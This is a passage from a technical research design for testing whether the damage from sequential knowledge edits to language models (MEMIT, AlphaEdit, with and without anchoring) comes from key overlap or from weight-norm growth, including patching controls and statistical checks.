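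The no-edit model should reproduce the original scores exactly, as it did in Anand's experiment. If it doesn't, the testing code itself is introducing changes. The tester scales each noise version to change the layer's outputs on ordinary text as much as the edits do.

### Published runs of parts of the design

The closest published experiment tests two editors, each with and without anchoring. The table shows when Liu, Zhu and colleagues first recorded an overall score of 60 or lower.

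| Model and editor | Edits before collapse, no anchor | Edits before collapse, anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 4,000 | None by 20,877 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 17,000 | None by 20,877 |

In Llama-3-8B, anchoring let MEMIT make 3.75 times as many edits before the model collapsed, and switching from MEMIT to AlphaEdit allowed 10 times as many. If the two gains multiplied, the model would have collapsed after about 15,000 edits with anchored AlphaEdit, but it was still working after 20,877. Each change may therefore help more when the other is in place.

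However, these runs can't fill the four cells of the crossed design, because AlphaEdit differs from MEMIT in its size penalty as well as in key overlap, and the overall score counts failed edits along with damage to facts that weren't edited.

In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li tested edits at two positions, the end of the prompt and the subject, each with and without protection for past keys. After 300 edits to Qwen3-4B, protection raised the MMLU score from 47.3 to 52.0 for edits at the end of the prompt, and from 60.2 to 62.9 for edits at the subject. Both factors change the overlap between edits, but neither holds the weight norm fixed. Repeating the four runs with anchoring would add the missing control for norm growth.

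### Building the streams

The tester first uses the unedited model to compute the whitened key of every candidate subject. One matrix multiplication then gives p for every pair. Hu and colleagues found that 128 facts were enough to describe the distribution of p, but an experiment needs a larger pool. CounterFact's 21,919 records give about 480 million ordered pairs. If only one in 100,000 had an overlap above 0.2, about 4,800 would still be available. The tester should leave out pairs that share a subject.

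A single overlapping edit matters less as the number of edits grows. Suppose a high-overlap bystander has a p of 0.2 with one edit and ±0.01 with all the others, while a low-overlap bystander has ±0.01 with every edit. If the residuals are unrelated and equally long, displacement is proportional to total overlap, the square root of the summed squares of p. After 100 edits, total overlap is 0.22 for the first bystander and 0.10 for the second. After 1,000 edits, it is 0.37 and 0.32, so the contrast has almost disappeared. Giving the high-overlap bystander ten overlapping edits instead of one would restore the contrast to 0.71 against 0.32.

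Each edit in stream 1 needs a partner in stream 2 with the same relation, the same new answer and an old answer of the same length. For example, one CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. Its partner could make the same change for another native Dutch speaker. Without this matching, one stream might push values in more harmful directions than the other.

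The two bystander groups should match in the same way. Answer length matters because a longer answer's log-probability is summed over more tokens. The model also has to know the facts well. When Anand required confident, correct answers under three prompt templates, only 174 of 500 candidates passed, so two groups of 100 would need about 575 candidates. No bystander fact should appear in either edit stream.

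### Checks after editing

Before looking at the damage, the tester should check that each manipulation changed only what it was meant to change.

| Measure | High against low overlap | Free against anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Total overlap with the stream | Different | Same |
| Norm ratio and activation share | Same | Different |
| Residual length | Same | Different, mostly in later edits |
| Success of each edit just after it is made | Same | Same |
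| Agreement between residual directions | Same | Same |

The last row matters because Cao et al. and Ma et al. both trace part of the interference to directions that the edits share.

A simple check for a direction shared by the residuals is the length of their mean vector. For 1,000 unrelated residuals of length 1, it should be about 0.03, and a value of 0.3 would indicate a strong shared direction. Anchoring could create a shared direction, because shortening a target removes part of the old value. If the old values have a component in common, the anchored residuals will all point partly against that component.

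The tester should also compare each bystander's actual displacement with the interference sum. In a single-layer editor the two must agree apart from rounding, so a mismatch means the code or the recorded values of p are wrong.

### What the four cells would show

Suppose total overlap is 0.2 for one set of bystanders and 0.02 for the other, and edit size is 1 with anchoring and 3 without. The amounts of damage below are illustrative.

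| Cause of the damage | High overlap, anchored | High overlap, free | Low overlap, anchored | Low overlap, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Norm alone | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Overlap times size | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Overlap times size, plus a separate norm effect of 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

If damage is a pure product, removing the anchor triples it at both levels of overlap. The effects are then additive on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. They would still be additive if damage grew with the square of displacement, but removing the anchor would then increase damage ninefold.

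If norm growth also does damage separately from overlap, this pattern no longer holds. Removing the anchor then multiplies damage by 4.5 for high-overlap bystanders and by 18 for low-overlap ones. Damage to the low-overlap bystanders rises from 0.02 to 0.36, compared with 0.06 if there is no separate norm effect. The low-overlap cell without the anchor is therefore the most informative of the four.

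Subtracting the cells instead of taking logarithms would miss this. In both of the last two rows, removing the anchor adds 0.36 more damage at high overlap than at low overlap, so the standard test for an interaction would give the same result with or without the separate effect.

Some damage may be the same in all four cells, for instance if any stream of edits makes the model answer more briefly. Adding 0.1 to every cell of the pure product gives 0.30, 0.70, 0.12 and 0.16. Removing the anchor then multiplies damage by 2.3 at high overlap and only 1.3 at low overlap, whereas a separate norm effect would give the larger multiple at low overlap. Some facts gain probability after an edit, which makes their damage negative, so the tester should average the damage within each cell before taking logarithms.

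Finally, overlap could cause damage by enlarging the weights. This would depend on overlap between the edits themselves, so the four cells would look the same as if norm growth alone were the cause. Detecting it requires a third stream of edits that overlap with each other but not with either group of bystanders. If this stream enlarges the weights more than the others do and harms both groups more, and anchoring removes the extra harm, then overlap probably does cause damage by enlarging the weights.

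### Restoring the bystander's own value

Two further tests repair one part of the edited model's computation and measure how much of the lost answer returns. In the first, the tester runs a bystander prompt through the edited model and replaces the edited layer's output at the last token of the subject with the original value, W₀k. The recovery is

(patched − edited) / (original − edited)

where each term is the log-probability of the original answer. If that is −0.5 before editing, −2.5 after editing and −1.0 with the patch, the patch recovers 75% of the loss.

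A large recovery means that the damage passed through the bystander's own value, as the overlap explanation predicts, but it doesn't show whether the value had turned in the wrong direction or become too long. For example, if the original value is (3, 0) and the edited one is (3, 3), replacing the edited value with (4.24, 0) restores only its direction, and replacing it with (2.12, 2.12) restores only its length. Comparing the recovery from each replacement shows whether direction or length matters more.

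Restoring the layer's output at every token should bring back the original answer exactly, because a single-layer edit changes nothing else. If it doesn't, the patching code has an error. Any damage that remains after restoring only the subject token must involve the other tokens in the prompt.

### Restoring the layer's share of the output

The second test multiplies the edited layer's output at every token by a factor c, chosen to return the layer to its original share of the total. If the share was s₀ before editing and is s now, and the other modules' outputs stay the same, then

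c = s₀(1 − s) / (s(1 − s₀))

In the AlphaEdit run that Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues measured, layer 8's share rose from 1% to 7%. Returning that layer alone to 1% would need a c of about 0.13. Later layers may respond to the change, so the tester has to adjust c until the measured share is 1%. In a layer without a bias term, scaling by c is equivalent to shrinking the whole matrix, but c is set by the layer's outputs instead of its weight norm.

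| Own value restored | Share restored | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | No recovery | Overlap turned the bystander's value in a harmful direction |
| No recovery | Recovers | Large outputs at other words outweighed the other layers |
| Recovers | Recovers | The bystander's own value had become too long |
| No recovery | No recovery | Edits turned the values at other words in harmful directions |

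Partial recoveries are likely in practice, and they don't have to add up to 100%, because later layers respond nonlinearly.

### Controls for the restorations

Any large change to an internal vector might alter an answer, so both tests need controls. The controls for the first test are a random correction of the same length as the real one and an equally long correction perpendicular to the real one. Neither should restore the answer as often as the real correction does.

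*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used similar controls to study cases where rewording a prompt made Qwen3-32B answer incorrectly. Moving the output of one attention module toward its value for the original wording repaired 16 of 37 failures. Random directions of matched size repaired none in 148 attempts, but directions borrowed from other questions with the same correct answer letter repaired 10 of 148. If random directions had been the only control, the real correction would have looked more specific to its question than it was. For knowledge edits, the perpendicular control should therefore be made from another bystander's correction by removing any part that points along the real one.

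In the scaling test, the tester can shrink an unedited layer's output by the same factor, and shrink the same layer in the unedited model. If shrinking any layer restores the answers, the edited layer's share was not the reason.

The choice of layer and the rule for counting a repair should be final before the main run. Hu, Wang and colleagues found no clear benefit in their first test across all cases. They revised their rule, finalized it and tested it on 250 new questions, where the patch repaired 13 of 27 failures.

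### What can go wrong

If the editor changes several layers, weight-norm growth in the lower layers can raise key overlap in the higher ones, so norm and overlap remain correlated. Recomputing p at the end of each run would show this.

Failed edits can look like low spillover, because an edit that doesn't change the model can't damage its other knowledge. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* warns that high neighborhood scores can arise trivially. LyapLock, an editor designed to limit cumulative damage, is an example in the results of Liu, Zhu and colleagues. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, its locality was 83.1%, almost the same as the unedited model's 83.7%, but only 47.6% of its edits had succeeded.

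Dropping failed edits from the analysis would make the streams unequal. It is better to match the streams on success immediately after each edit and to count later forgetting as part of the damage.

A collapsed model can't be used in the comparison, because every bystander fails regardless of its overlap. Editing should therefore stop at the last checkpoint where all four models still work. That point depends on how the edits are grouped. Llama-3-8B collapsed by 400 edits when MEMIT made them one at a time, but *Spectral Characterization* found stable performance until about 1,000 edits when they were made in rounds of 100. A pilot run can find a number of edits that keeps all four models working but is large enough for the norm ratios to separate.

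With too few repetitions, an experiment can miss a large effect or show one that isn't real. MEMIT and AlphaEdit give identical results when they repeat the same edits in the same order, so Anand varied the order. With gentle LoRA edits to Mistral-7B-Instruct, selective-prediction error rose by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 in three orders. The 95% confidence interval for the average rise is about −0.03 to 0.22. The rise was still far above the noise control in every order, so the uncertainty is mainly about the size of the effect. If the variation stayed the same, about 14 runs would narrow the interval to ±0.03.

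New pairs of streams are better than new orders of the same facts, because they also test whether the result holds for other edits. Extra bystanders can't replace new pairs, since all bystanders in one model share the same norm ratio. At MEMIT's speed of 5.2 seconds per edit, 14 pairs of 300-edit streams, each with and without anchoring, would take about a day on one H100 GPU.

Finally, later layers may compensate for a disturbance and hide it. To check, the tester can divide the displacement of the final residual stream by the displacement at the edited layer. If a value at the edited layer moves by 1.2 in two models, but the final vector moves by 1.2 in one and 0.4 in the other, later layers absorbed much more of the change in the second.

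Hu, Wang and colleagues combined a similar ratio, computed across a few layers, with the size of the incoming change and the model's original confidence. The combination ranked a failing prompt above a successful one about 95% of the time in Qwen3-32B. They caution that a shrinking disturbance doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a small change in a harmful direction can still make the answer wrong. Holding the later modules' outputs at their unedited values would show how much damage the edit does without their compensation.
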